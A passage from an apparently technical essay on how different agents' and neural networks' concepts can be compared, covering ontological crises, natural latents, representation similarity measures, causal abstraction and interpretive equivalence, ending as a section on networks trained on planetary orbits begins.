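The first condition lets the agent predict an action's result by translating its state into the old ontology, predicting there and translating the result back. De Blanc requires the same in the other direction. He measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as one becomes a worse approximation to the other. A program then adjusts both maps to make the total divergence as small as it can.

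De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The best of ten runs mapped each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, the second cell to the second and the fourth to the third. It divided the middle cell almost evenly between the two inner cells of the old corridor. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right end, as one would hope. De Blanc remarks that translating a state into the other ontology and back nearly recovers it. That is true of the ends, but the middle cell comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.28.

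He calls the method ad hoc. It becomes too slow for large ontologies, and it does not cover continuous models or an agent whose sensors change. It also returns the best map it can find even if nothing in the new ontology resembles what the agent valued. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes an alternative in which the designer specifies the objects that matter and the agent looks for a match in the model it has learned, failing or continuing to search if it finds none. With either method, the designer does not know in advance which concepts will have a counterpart in the agent's new model.

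### Mediation and redundancy

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. The agents are empirically equivalent with respect to X₁ and X₂, but they may use different latent variables. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice explains a list of numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a large neural network. Wentworth and Lorell give conditions under which Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses. Anyone who knew the value of Bob's variable could then work out the value of hers.

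Their answer uses two properties. A latent variable Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ if it explains everything that the two have to do with each other. Once we know Λ, learning X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

A latent variable is redundant if X₁ and X₂ each determine it on their own. A variable that is both mediating and redundant is a natural latent.

Temperature is their standard example. For a gas at equilibrium in a closed container, let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two small regions some distance apart. Each region contains so many molecules that its state alone gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, which makes temperature redundant. Once the temperature is known, the state of one region gives almost no further information about the other, so temperature mediates.

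A variable can have one property without the other. The positions and velocities of all the molecules in the first region mediate, because they include everything about X₁ that could be relevant to X₂. But they are not redundant, because they cannot be determined from the second region. Whether the gas is above 300 kelvin is redundant if its temperature is not too close to that value. But it does not mediate, because the two regions also share information about how far the temperature is from 300.

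### Why a mediator determines whatever is redundant

The main theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose Λ is a mediator, so X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, and R is redundant, so it can be calculated from either X₁ or X₂ alone with the same result. For a given value of Λ, let p be the probability that R equals r. The two calculations are independent, so both give r with probability p². But they always agree, so both give r with probability p. Hence p = p², so p is 0 or 1. R therefore has exactly one value for each value of Λ, which makes it a function of Λ.

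It follows that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's, provided that his mediates. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob can always use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂, and he can use X₂ for the same reason. If Alice's latent must be a function of every mediating latent Bob might use, it must be a function of X₁ and also of X₂, which makes it redundant. So if Alice's latent mediates, it is guaranteed to be a function of any mediating latent Bob uses exactly when it is natural.

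The words "among latents that mediate" are needed to exclude constants. As a reader pointed out in the discussion of *Natural Latents*, a constant is a function of everything, so it is always translatable even though it contains no information. Redundancy guarantees the translation, and mediation ensures that Alice's concept contains enough information to explain what the two parts of the world share. A latent that is not natural may still be a function of the one Bob uses, but Alice has no guarantee that it is.

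If Alice's and Bob's latents are both natural, each is both a mediator and redundant. The theorem then applies in both directions, so each latent determines the other and their values match one to one.

### Two batches of a thousand flips

Exact redundancy is rare, so Wentworth and Lorell measure how far a variable falls short of it. They use conditional entropy, H(Y | X), which is the average uncertainty about Y, in bits, that remains after learning X. If Y has two possible values, H(Y | X) ranges from 0, when X determines Y, to 1, when Y is still as uncertain as a fair coin toss.

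In the worked example, Carol has a coin whose bias, or chance of heads, is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which is effectively whichever side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, because the flips are independent once we know it. The first batch's median is only approximately redundant, because the second batch usually but not always has the same median.

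On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, so the second batch leaves substantial uncertainty about the first median only when the bias is between about 0.47 and 0.53. That happens about 6 per cent of the time, and the uncertainty is then about one bit, so a rough estimate of the average is 0.06 bits.

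In the approximate version of the theorem, the mediator determines the redundant variable to within the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Here that is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Wentworth and Lorell leave it to the reader to tighten this to 0.058 bits, using the fact that the first batch determines its own median exactly. The true figure, calculated directly from the bias, is about 0.04 bits.

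The bias therefore almost determines the median, but the median gives little information about the bias. The median is also not a natural latent, because it does not mediate between the two batches. Even when we already know that heads were the majority in both, finding 900 heads in the first means the second probably had about 900 too.

### If the predictions agree only approximately

The theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it requires Alice and Bob to make exactly the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives an example in which two agents' predictions differ. A channel takes in a million random bits and puts out a million bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's hypothesis a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. The natural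 latent is the whole message for the first agent but empty for the second, because the second expects almost no correlation between input and output.

These agents nearly agree by the usual measure, because the divergence between their distributions is about 50 bits in either direction, which is tiny compared with a million. If the channel does copy its input, the second agent will guess badly for about the first 50 bits of output, then switch to the first agent's hypothesis and predict the rest correctly, so its average error over the whole message will be almost zero.

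One reader replied that these two agents legitimately live in "very epistemically different worlds", and that networks and people trained on similar data are unlikely to differ in this way. That seems right, and it suggests that the measure is partly at fault. But engineers commonly train and grade networks on this kind of average error, so a good score does not show that the theorem applies. The post also describes a partial repair, which constructs the latent by a special sampling procedure. The natural latents of similar distributions then match to within some error, but the bound on that error grows with the number of observables. *Natural Latents* says in its discussion that a version of the theory based on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of learning from data, has the robustness that the theorem lacks.

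The requirement also limits how much the theorem can help an agent in an ontological crisis. Temperature is a natural latent, so a goal about temperature should survive the move from classical to quantum physics if both predict the same things about the gas. But agents usually replace an ontology because it made a wrong prediction. The agent in the corridor, for example, expected to get from the left end to the right end in three moves, but it needs four. Wentworth and Lorell therefore claim only that natural latents carry over for the parts of the world that the old theory predicted correctly.

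### Where to draw the line between the observables

Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂, and the division can change which latent is natural. Suppose the engineer makes two perfect recordings of the same weight and spring, pulling the weight a random distance before each. Let X₁ be the first recording and X₂ the second. They share only the constant c in the rule for the next position. We can work out c from either recording, and once we know c, neither recording helps us predict the other, so c is a natural latent.

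Now let X₁ contain the first half of both recordings and X₂ the second half of both. The two parts share much more information, because we can predict how a swing will continue from its beginning. The natural latent includes the size and timing of both swings as well as c. Neither division gives the mass separately from the stiffness.

Separating "this recording" from "that recording" already requires a small piece of ontology. The theorem therefore derives further agreement about concepts from some initial agreement, without explaining where the initial agreement comes from. This assumption is easy to grant for two people looking at the same container of gas, but harder to judge for a network that receives one long stream of numbers.

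The number of observables matters too. A thousand rolls of a biased die can count as a thousand observables or as two, each a batch of 500 rolls. Wentworth and Lorell recommend the batches because their bound on the error grows with the number of observables.

### Whether there is anything to translate

For most pairs of observables, no exact natural latent exists. Information theorists studied the two halves of the problem separately before anyone combined them. According to *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (2022), Péter Gács and János Körner proposed the first measure of what two variables have in common, in 1973, and Aaron Wyner proposed another in 1975. The Gács–Körner measure is the information in the largest variable that one can compute from either observable alone. Wyner's is the least information that a mediator can contain. *Two classical answers to what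 do two variables share*, published in June 2026, shows that an exact natural latent exists only if the two measures are equal.

The mutual information, the number of bits one observable reveals about the other, always lies between the other two quantities. The table gives all three for a random bit and a copy of it that is sometimes wrong. Its last column uses a formula from *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case* (2019).

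| Chance that the copy is wrong | Bits computable from either one | Mutual information | Bits needed to explain the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0.955 | 0.995 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |

The slightest noise reduces the Gács–Körner measure to zero. If two bits can take every combination of values, a function of the first can always agree with a function of the second only if both functions are constant. Two variables can therefore be "highly correlated and yet have nothing explicitly in common", in the words of *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015).

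Natural latents are therefore useful mainly as approximations, and a second post, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, calculates how good these can be. It measures redundancy error by how much the second observable would still reveal about the latent after someone has seen the first. For two measurements that follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, every exact mediator has an average redundancy error of at least

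½ log₂(1 + ρ)

bits per measurement. This approaches half a bit as the correlation approaches 1, and drops to zero only when the two measurements are identical. If one tolerates some mediation error as well, the larger of the two errors can fall to about a fifth of a bit for highly correlated measurements.

The same half bit appears with Carol's coin. Her first 1,000 flips provide about 4.4 bits of information about the bias, and the second 1,000 would add about half a bit. Longer batches do not remove this remainder, because doubling the data always sharpens the estimate by the same factor. But the first batch provides more information as it grows, so the remainder shrinks relative to that information. The result rules out perfectly shared concepts in a noisy world but allows concepts that two observers share well enough for most purposes.

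These calculations allow a looser kind of natural latent, called stochastic. A comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gives the example of a bathroom where the temperature affects whether the mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples. Suppose both change at about the same temperature. From either one, you can then infer nearly everything about the temperature that you could infer from the other, but you can't infer the exact temperature. A deterministic natural latent, the kind in the 2025 theorem, would be something like whether the temperature is above or below the point where the mirror fogs.

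In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, an approximate deterministic one does too. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found a fatal flaw in it. A year later, Lorell proved the result with the help of AI systems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* states that for any two observables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of the best stochastic one. Others soon reduced the multiple to 698 and then to 96, and it cannot be lower than about 1.95. A further proof covers any number of observables.

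The result's usefulness depends on the size of the multiple. With a multiple of 96, a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.001 bits guarantees that a deterministic latent exists with an error below 0.1 bits. But if the stochastic error is 0.1 bits, the deterministic error could be as large as 9.6 bits, far more information than most simple concepts contain.

### A guarantee in one direction

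Now let Alice be a scientist and Bob an AI system. If the scientist's concept of temperature is natural, it is a function of the system's latent, but the reverse need not hold. The system might track every molecule in one region of the gas, and nobody can recover that information from the temperature. A human concept can therefore be recoverable from a world model that also contains much that people have no concepts for. The scientist's concept captures all of the system's latent only if that latent is natural too.

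The assumption that Bob's latent mediates is reasonable for a network that predicts well. If the network's activations after reading X₁ keep everything in X₁ that helps predict X₂, they mediate between X₁ and X₂. So if the engineer trains a network on many different springs, and it perfectly predicts the rest of each recording from that recording's beginning, its activations must determine c.

But this result is weaker than it sounds, because a system that merely stored its input would also satisfy the theorem, since X₁ is itself a mediator. We wouldn't say that a recording contains the concept of a spring's frequency. The theorem has no condition like Li and colleagues' to exclude quantities that are just as easy to compute from the raw input. It also gives no method for finding the function from Bob's latent to Alice's, and that function may be very complicated.

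A reader of *Natural Latents* suggested a practical use for the one-way guarantee. An AI system could observe something that people have not seen, and people could then work out the variable they care about from the system's latent. The difficulty, the reader added, is that people often care about things that ordinary sensors do not determine. In reply, the authors expected such updates to run into the problem of approximate agreement. They also said that anyone who tries to apply the theory directly to language models is "probably very deeply confused".

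A related theory, Sam Eisenstat's condensation, deals with world models that have many latent variables. It attaches each variable to the set of observables it helps to explain. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* gives the example of 36 points on a plane that fall into four clusters, which in turn fall into two groups. One variable describes the shape all the clusters share, others give the centre of each group, and others the centre of each cluster. In the ideal case, any single point determines every variable attached to it. If Alice and Bob both have ideal models of this kind, each of Alice's variables is a function of the variables Bob attaches to the same set of points or to larger sets that include it. The agreement between two natural latents is the special case in which each agent has one variable, attached to all the observables. Condensation is more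 useful for comparing ontologies because it can match a hierarchy of concepts one variable at a time.

### Compared with definitional equivalence

The theorem about natural latents resembles definitional equivalence in that the value of Bob's latent determines the value of Alice's, just as the facts about "less than" determine those about "less than or equal to". But the theorem concerns one variable at a time, and it guarantees this in only one direction unless both variables are natural.

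The theorem allows a looser connection between the two latents than an explicit definition, which is a finite formula that works in every model of a theory. The function from Bob's latent to Alice's may be an enormous lookup table, and it only has to work for one probability distribution. If the engineer changes the experiment in a way that changes the distribution, the old function may fail.

The theorem is stricter in another respect, because Alice's and Bob's latents must both explain the same X₁ and X₂. This rules out matches like those between pollen and share prices, or between Newman's coins and a family. Philosophers had to add a connection to shared observations to the formal criteria, but the theorem already includes one.

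This criterion also allows for error, which definitional equivalence does not. If Bob's latent determines Alice's to within 0.1 bits, and a third agent's determines Bob's to within 0.1 bits, then the third agent's determines Alice's to within 0.2 bits. Errors accumulate along a chain of translations, as they do for approximate predictions, but here the total is known to be at most the sum of the errors at each step.

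Even an exact match between two natural latents shows only which values of one correspond to which values of the other. If one system stores the temperature in degrees Celsius and another stores the same digits in reverse order, the two numbers count as the same latent under the theorem, although the second jumps up and down as the gas warms. The number that alternated the digits of position and velocity jumps in the same way.

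## Comparing two networks by what happens inside them

Suppose an engineer trains a second network on the same recordings of the spring. Both networks predict well, but nobody has extracted a theory from either. The engineer can compare them directly by looking for a function that maps one network's activations to the other's. The engineer can also require that function to be simple, because a function can preserve all the information in a number while making it much harder to use, as reversing the digits of a temperature does. Alternatively, the engineer can test each network against a candidate algorithm. A method published in 2026 is meant to determine whether two networks share an algorithm without anyone having to specify it.

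### Matching activations

To measure representation similarity, researchers run two networks on the same inputs and ask how nearly a linear transformation turns one set of activations into the other. A standard tool is canonical correlation analysis, which Harold Hotelling introduced in 1936. It looks for a weighted sum of the first network's activations and a weighted sum of the second's that have the highest possible correlation across the inputs. Call that correlation ρ₁. It then looks for the best pair of sums that are uncorrelated with the pair already found, which gives ρ₂, and so on. If each network has m activations, the score is the average:

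m_CCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₘ) / m

The score is 1 when each set of activations is a linear transformation of the other, and 0 when no weighted sum of one network's activations correlates with any weighted sum of the other's.

The table gives the activations of three small networks at four moments in one swing of the weight. Network A stores position and velocity.

| Moment | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
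| at the right end | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| passing the middle, moving left | 0, −1 | −1, 1 | −1, 0 |
| at the left end | −1, 0 | −1, −1 | 0, −1 |
| passing the middle, moving right | 0, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 1 |

Network B stores the sum and the difference of A's two numbers, so A and B score 1. Network C has the same pairs as A, but with the second and third swapped. The sum of the two activations is 1, −1, −1, 1 in both A and C, so ρ₁ is 1. The difference is 1, 1, −1, −1 in A and 1, −1, 1, −1 in C, and these are uncorrelated, so ρ₂ is 0 and the score is 0.5. C still has a different pair for each moment, so it has lost no information, but it scores lower than B because no linear rule turns its activations into A's.

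Researchers disagree about which transformations a similarity measure should ignore. Simon Kornblith and colleagues argued in 2019 for ignoring only rotations and reflections, because the relative sizes of activations matter. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) propose ignoring changes that don't affect a network's outputs. Physicists ignore gauge transformations of a potential for much the same reason.

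### When identical outputs force a linear match

Many language models and image classifiers turn their last layer of activations into probabilities in the same way. For an input x, the network computes a list of m activations, f(x). It also has a fixed list of m numbers, g(y), for each possible output y. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives a score, f(x)·g(y), called a logit. The probability of y is then

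p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y′.

By a theorem that Roeder and colleagues published in 2021, if two networks of this form give the same probabilities for every input, their activations are linear transformations of each other. The proof is short. Pick one output y₀ for reference. The denominators cancel when we subtract logarithms, which leaves

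log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

If a second network, with lists f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities, the right-hand side must be the same for both networks. Each choice of y gives one such equation, and we can solve m of them for the m entries of f(x) if none of the differences g(y) − g(y₀) is a combination of the others. The solution has the form f(x) = A f′(x), where A is the same table of numbers for every input. If the activations meet a similar condition, we can also go back from f to f′. Together these conditions are called diversity. Nielsen and colleagues think that language models easily meet them. GPT-2, for example, chooses among about 50,000 outputs, many times the number of activations in its last layer.

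The engineer's networks predict a single number, so the theorem does not cover them. It would cover them if each network instead gave a probability for each of a thousand narrow ranges of position.

The theorem is also limited to the last layer. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, extend it to earlier layers, at the price of some error. Suppose the layers after the one of interest stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. If two networks have the same outputs, their activations in that layer then match up to a rotation, a reflection and a shift, with an error of at most

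ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ,

where c and Δ do not depend on the network. If the later layers preserve distances exactly, the error is zero. It rises quickly after that, because the square root is already 0.14 when L is 1 per cent, and 0.46 when L is 10 per cent. The authors admit that L is hard to measure in a real network.

Nelson and colleagues also separate two properties that earlier work had often treated as one. A representation is statistically identifiable if every training run produces the same one, up to a simple transformation. It is structurally identifiable if it also matches the factors that produced the data. Networks A and B agree perfectly, but B has no unit for position and none for velocity. Proving structural identifiability requires a further assumption about how the hidden factors produce the data. Nelson and colleagues suggest applying independent component analysis, which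 looks for the directions in which activations vary independently. In a network trained on microscope images of cells, this method separated biological differences from differences between batches of the experiment.

### When outputs nearly agree

Two separately trained networks almost never give exactly the same probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues proved in 2025 that even when the probabilities are close, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the networks' activations need not be similar.

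The construction treats f(x) and g(y) as arrows. A network gives the highest probability to the output whose arrow points most nearly the same way as the input's. A second network is built from the first by reassigning the same output arrows to different outputs, then turning each input's arrow so that it makes the same angle as before with the arrow of its most probable output. Both networks still have the same most probable output for every input, but the inputs are arranged differently, as in A and C. Lengthening the output arrows pushes the probability of that output close to 1 in both networks, so their probabilities converge while the arrangements stay as different as before. In a numerical test, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the arrows grew from length 3 to length 18, and m_CCA never rose above 0.001.

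Something similar happens in ordinary training. Nielsen and colleagues trained classifiers with only two activations in the last layer on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In one network the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The two networks did about equally well on test images, but their m_CCA was only 0.55. Their output probabilities differed a lot, with a divergence of about 1.1, so the example shows that training can rearrange the classes but not that it does so in networks whose outputs nearly agree. Wider networks may be less prone to this rearrangement, since they learned more similar activations on artificial data.

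The theorem fails for near agreement because the divergence gives improbable outputs almost no weight. If a network lowers the probability of an output from one in a million to one in a billion, the divergence hardly changes, but the logarithm changes by 6.9, and the proof depends on logarithms. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, therefore compare the logits themselves, and prove that a small enough distance between them does guarantee a high m_CCA. They also show how little the divergence guarantees. If neither network gives any output a probability below τ, then

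squared logit distance ≤ (4 (ln τ)² / τ) × divergence.

When τ is one in a million, a divergence of 0.001 guarantees only that the squared distance is below about 760,000. The natural latents theorem has a similar weakness when two agents' predictions differ slightly.

Nielsen and colleagues tested this by training student networks to imitate a teacher network. On an artificial task with seven labels, all the students matched the teacher's accuracy of 99.9 per cent. Students trained to reduce the divergence had an m_CCA of 0.58 with the teacher, compared with 0.999 for those trained on logits. On pictures of birds, the divergence-trained students named the birds at least as well as the teacher, but linear probes on these students for attributes such as crest colour did barely better than guessing. The logit-trained students also ended up with the lower divergence on both tasks, so part of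 their advantage may come from imitating the teacher better overall. Even so, a probe that works on one network may not work on another that is equally accurate.

### Causal abstraction on a small sum

Matching activations may include some that the network never uses. Causal abstraction tests what the activations do. Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and the engineer suspects that it adds the first two and then the third. The test has four steps:

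1. Choose an algorithm. Here it computes S = a + b and then S + c.
2. Align its variables with parts of the network, for instance by guessing that a certain unit holds S.
3. Swap values. Run the network on 6, 5 and 9 and record the unit's activation. Then run it on 1, 2 and 3, but put the recorded activation in place of the unit's own.
4. Check the output. Making the same swap in the algorithm gives (6 + 5) + 3 = 14, so the network should also answer 14.

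The answer is informative because other roles for the unit would give different numbers. If the unit held b + c, the network would output 1 + (5 + 9) = 15. If it held only a, the output would be 11, and if the network did not use the unit, the output would be 6. Researchers repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs, and the share of correct answers is called the interchange intervention accuracy. If every possible swap gives the right answer, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

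A definition that Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern gave in 2019 requires each variable to have its own group of units, but networks often spread a variable over units that also carry something else. For example, one unit might hold h₁ = a + b + c and another h₂ = a + b − c, with h₁ as the network's output. Neither unit holds S = a + b, but half their sum is S and half their difference is c. Atticus Geiger and colleagues therefore allowed an alignment map, a reversible function that converts the activations into new coordinates before the swap and converts them back afterwards. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the units hold 6 and 0, and the new coordinates are 3 and 3. For 6, 5 and 9, the units hold 20 and 2, and the coordinates are 11 and 9. Replacing the first run's first coordinate with the second run's gives 11 and 3, which convert back to activations of 14 and 8. The network then outputs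 14, the correct answer for S = 11 and c = 3. This map is linear, as are the maps that Geiger's method looks for, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity.

### Almost any network fits almost any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some such restriction the test is empty. They allow any reversible alignment map, and swap only values that arise from real inputs. Any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that performs the task, given four further assumptions:

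- The possible inputs can be listed.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

In the adding network, for example, if every input produces its own pattern of activations, a map can act as a lookup table. It identifies a, b and c from the pattern and labels the pattern with whatever value the algorithm requires, such as a + b or b + c. After the swap, it looks up a pattern that makes the remaining layers give the algorithm's answer. The map is then carrying out the algorithm itself, so we learn nothing about the network when the test succeeds. Newman objected to Russell on much the same grounds, that the required relation could always be constructed.

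The experiments go further than the theorem because they include networks that cannot do the task. In one task, a language model should complete "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". Sutter and colleagues trained flexible alignment maps on Pythia, a family of language models. The maps reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy even on untrained versions with random weights, whereas linear maps came close to that only on fully trained networks. On a smaller task, two of the algorithm's variables were harder to find in the last layer with linear maps, but flexible maps obscured this difference by making every layer look equally good. One candidate algorithm scored only about 50 per cent throughout, even with flexible maps, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the maps being too small.

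Sutter and colleagues offer two replies to their own result, one of which is to allow only linear maps. On the naming task, the success of linear maps rose during training roughly as the network's own performance did, which suggests that these maps detect something the network has learned. But the researchers say they cannot justify this impression formally, and linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the network did.

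The other reply is to test the map on unfamiliar inputs. The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, and that map could be a lookup table, which has no output for an input it does not list. When the researchers trained maps on some names and tested them on others, accuracy was low. Testing on unfamiliar inputs seems the better restriction, because it doesn't assume how networks store information. It resembles Hudetz's requirement that one set of definitions must work for every model of a theory. The maps did work on new sentences with familiar names, so the engineer still has to decide how unfamiliar the test inputs should be.

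### Many explanations of one small network

Rival explanations can also arise without flexible maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found many of them in a network small enough to check the possibilities one by one. It had two hidden layers of three units and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to build this from simpler steps. For instance, one can check that at least one input is true and that not both are, or check for "the first without the second" and for "the second without the first".

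The paper tries both of the usual ways to explain a network. The first starts by looking for circuits, parts of the network that do the task when everything else is removed. It found 85 that made no errors. On average, 536 different assignments of logical steps to units were consistent with each circuit, for a total of 45,543. The second starts with an algorithm and searches for groups of units that pass every swap. It found 159 successful alignments across the two algorithms tested, including some for each.

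As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but adding tasks beyond four did not reduce it further.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses. A pragmatist can accept many explanations if each one helps to predict and control the network. Someone who wants a single explanation can demand more of it, such as accounting for every part of the network and justifying whatever it leaves out. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. They also suggest that there may be no way to find a single explanation, and compare the situation to Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which they describe as positing different entities but making the same predictions.

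That comparison slightly weakens their case, because Barrett found that those two theories are equivalent on one reasonable reading and inequivalent on others. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible whenever the algorithms differ or the same algorithm is located in different units. They leave out trivial variants, such as swapping 0 and 1, but do not ask whether one explanation could be translated into another, so some of the 45,543 explanations may be notational variants.

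### Comparing networks without explaining them

Comparing two networks by picking an explanation for each makes little sense if one network has thousands of explanations. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, compare whole families of networks instead. They call an account of a network's algorithm an interpretation, though not in the logician's sense, and they call any network that the account fits an implementation of it. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other.

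Nobody can list all the implementations, so Sun and Toneva sample some. They find the parts of a network that have no effect on the task and alter them. The result is a new network that should still work in the same way. The comparison then runs as follows:

1. Make two variants of network 1 and one of network 2.
2. Check whether the two variants of network 1 are closer to each other than the first of them is to the variant of network 2. Closeness here means how well a linear transformation turns each set of activations into the other.
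3. Do the same with the networks' roles reversed.
4. Repeat many times. Let p₁ and p₂ be how often the variants of the same network were closer, for network 1 and network 2.

The congruity of the two networks is

1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|.

If you can't tell from the activations which network a variant came from, both frequencies are about 0.5 and the congruity is about 1. If variants of the same network are always closer, both frequencies are 1 and the congruity is 0. Frequencies of 0.9 and 0.8 give a congruity of 0.3.

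The formula can give a perfect score to two networks whose variants are easy to tell apart. Suppose the variants of network 1 are nearly identical, while those of network 2 are scattered widely around them. Then p₁ is 1 and p₂ can be 0, which makes the congruity 1. Reporting both p₁ and p₂ would reveal such cases.

Sun and Toneva also prove bounds that relate the difference between two networks' activations to the difference between their interpretations. The upper bound is informative only if all the implementations of each interpretation are fairly similar. The lower bound subtracts several allowances for error from the difference in activations. By a lemma in the same paper, that difference can never exceed the allowances, so the lower bound is never above zero. The case for congruity therefore rests mainly on the experiments.

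### Six ways to detect a permutation

The main experiment used a task with known answers, in which a network receives ten numbers between 1 and 10 and must determine whether each number appears exactly once. Sun and Toneva wrote six programs for this task. Four begin by sorting the list. One of these then checks that odd and even numbers alternate. Another sorts in descending order, adds each number to its position in the list, and checks that all the sums are equal. The other two programs look for duplicates. One of them replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list and checks whether any two counts are the same.

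The researchers turned each program into a network, then trained 100 more networks for each one to follow the same steps. The trained networks had two to six layers and differed greatly in width. All 600 got at least 96 per cent of answers right, so it would be hard to distinguish them by their outputs.

| Networks compared | Average congruity |
|---|---|
| same program | high enough to be statistically indistinguishable |
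| within the group of four sorting programs | 0.43 |
| a sorting program and a duplicate-finding program | 0.01 |

Congruity thus distinguished networks that behave alike, and it scored programs that share a first step as partly similar. But the test conditions were favourable, because training had forced every network in a group to represent the same intermediate results. Networks trained without this constraint may mix several methods.

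The second experiment used networks that had learned freely. Earlier studies of the naming task had found that the small and medium versions of GPT-2 share a circuit, and that Pythia networks of all sizes share a different one. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each network by altering the attention heads outside its circuit, then compared activations on 200 sentences. Congruity averaged 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between them. If the method is right, researchers could study a Pythia network with 160 million parameters and apply what they learn to one with 2.8 billion.

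These numbers agree with the earlier studies, but they do not establish that congruity was detecting the circuits. GPT-2 and Pythia differ in their training data and design, which could make activations more alike within a family regardless of the method the networks use. Two Pythia networks were also unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 networks, and the authors do not know why. A better test would compare networks from one family that use different methods. The permutation networks come closest to this, since those with the same program matched even when their sizes were very different.

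Sun and Toneva also compared two tasks within GPT-2, identifying parts of speech and predicting the next piece of text. Congruity was 0.48 over all kinds of text, and higher when the next piece was a full stop or a closing bracket, which depend more on grammar than on meaning.

### The nearest philosophical criteria

Representation similarity is most like definitional equivalence. A score of 1 means that each network's activations can be defined from the other's by a single formula that holds for every input tested. This measure is stricter than definitional equivalence because the formula must be linear. A network that stored the size of the swing and the point in the cycle would score below 1 against network A, although each pair of quantities can be defined from the other. The measure is also looser because it compares only quantities, not laws. Nielsen and colleagues give an example in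 which two networks score 1 on both their activations f and their output lists g, yet assign different probabilities. Similarly, two theories can both use position and velocity but give different laws for how the weight moves.

The theorem of Roeder and colleagues is closer to Norton's argument that theories with provably identical predictions probably have matching structure. For networks that meet the diversity conditions, the predictions determine the structure of the last layer. But the proof works only because both networks turn activations into probabilities by the same formula. Newton's theory contains no such formula, so the theorem cannot be used to compare it with a network.

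Causal abstraction resembles a one-way translation because it defines the algorithm's variables from the network's activations, but those variables usually don't determine the activations. Unlike a translation, it also depends on what happens when someone changes an intermediate value. For example, one algorithm adds a and b first, while another adds b and c first. As theories about the values of these quantities, they are definitionally equivalent, because each can define the other's intermediate sum from a, b and c. Yet swapping the intermediate sum gives 14 in one and 15 in the other. The same is true of different ways of computing "exclusive or": they are definitionally equivalent but respond differently to interventions. Definitional equivalence would distinguish such algorithms only if both theories also included the effects of these interventions.

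Interpretive equivalence is nearly the same idea as logical equivalence, with networks in place of models. However, a logician can prove something about all models, while researchers measure congruity by sampling variants of particular networks. Sun and Toneva also have to fix an interpretation's level of detail in advance. They prove that without this restriction, researchers can always describe a network as a single step from input to output. All networks with the same outputs then share an interpretation, and interpretive equivalence becomes empirical equivalence.

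## What experiments on trained physics models have found

Several research groups have trained networks on physical systems whose theory is known, then checked what the networks learned. Planetary orbits are a good test because astronomers have predicted them in two quite different ways. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described each orbit as an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the Sun and r is the distance between them.

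### A network that predicts orbits

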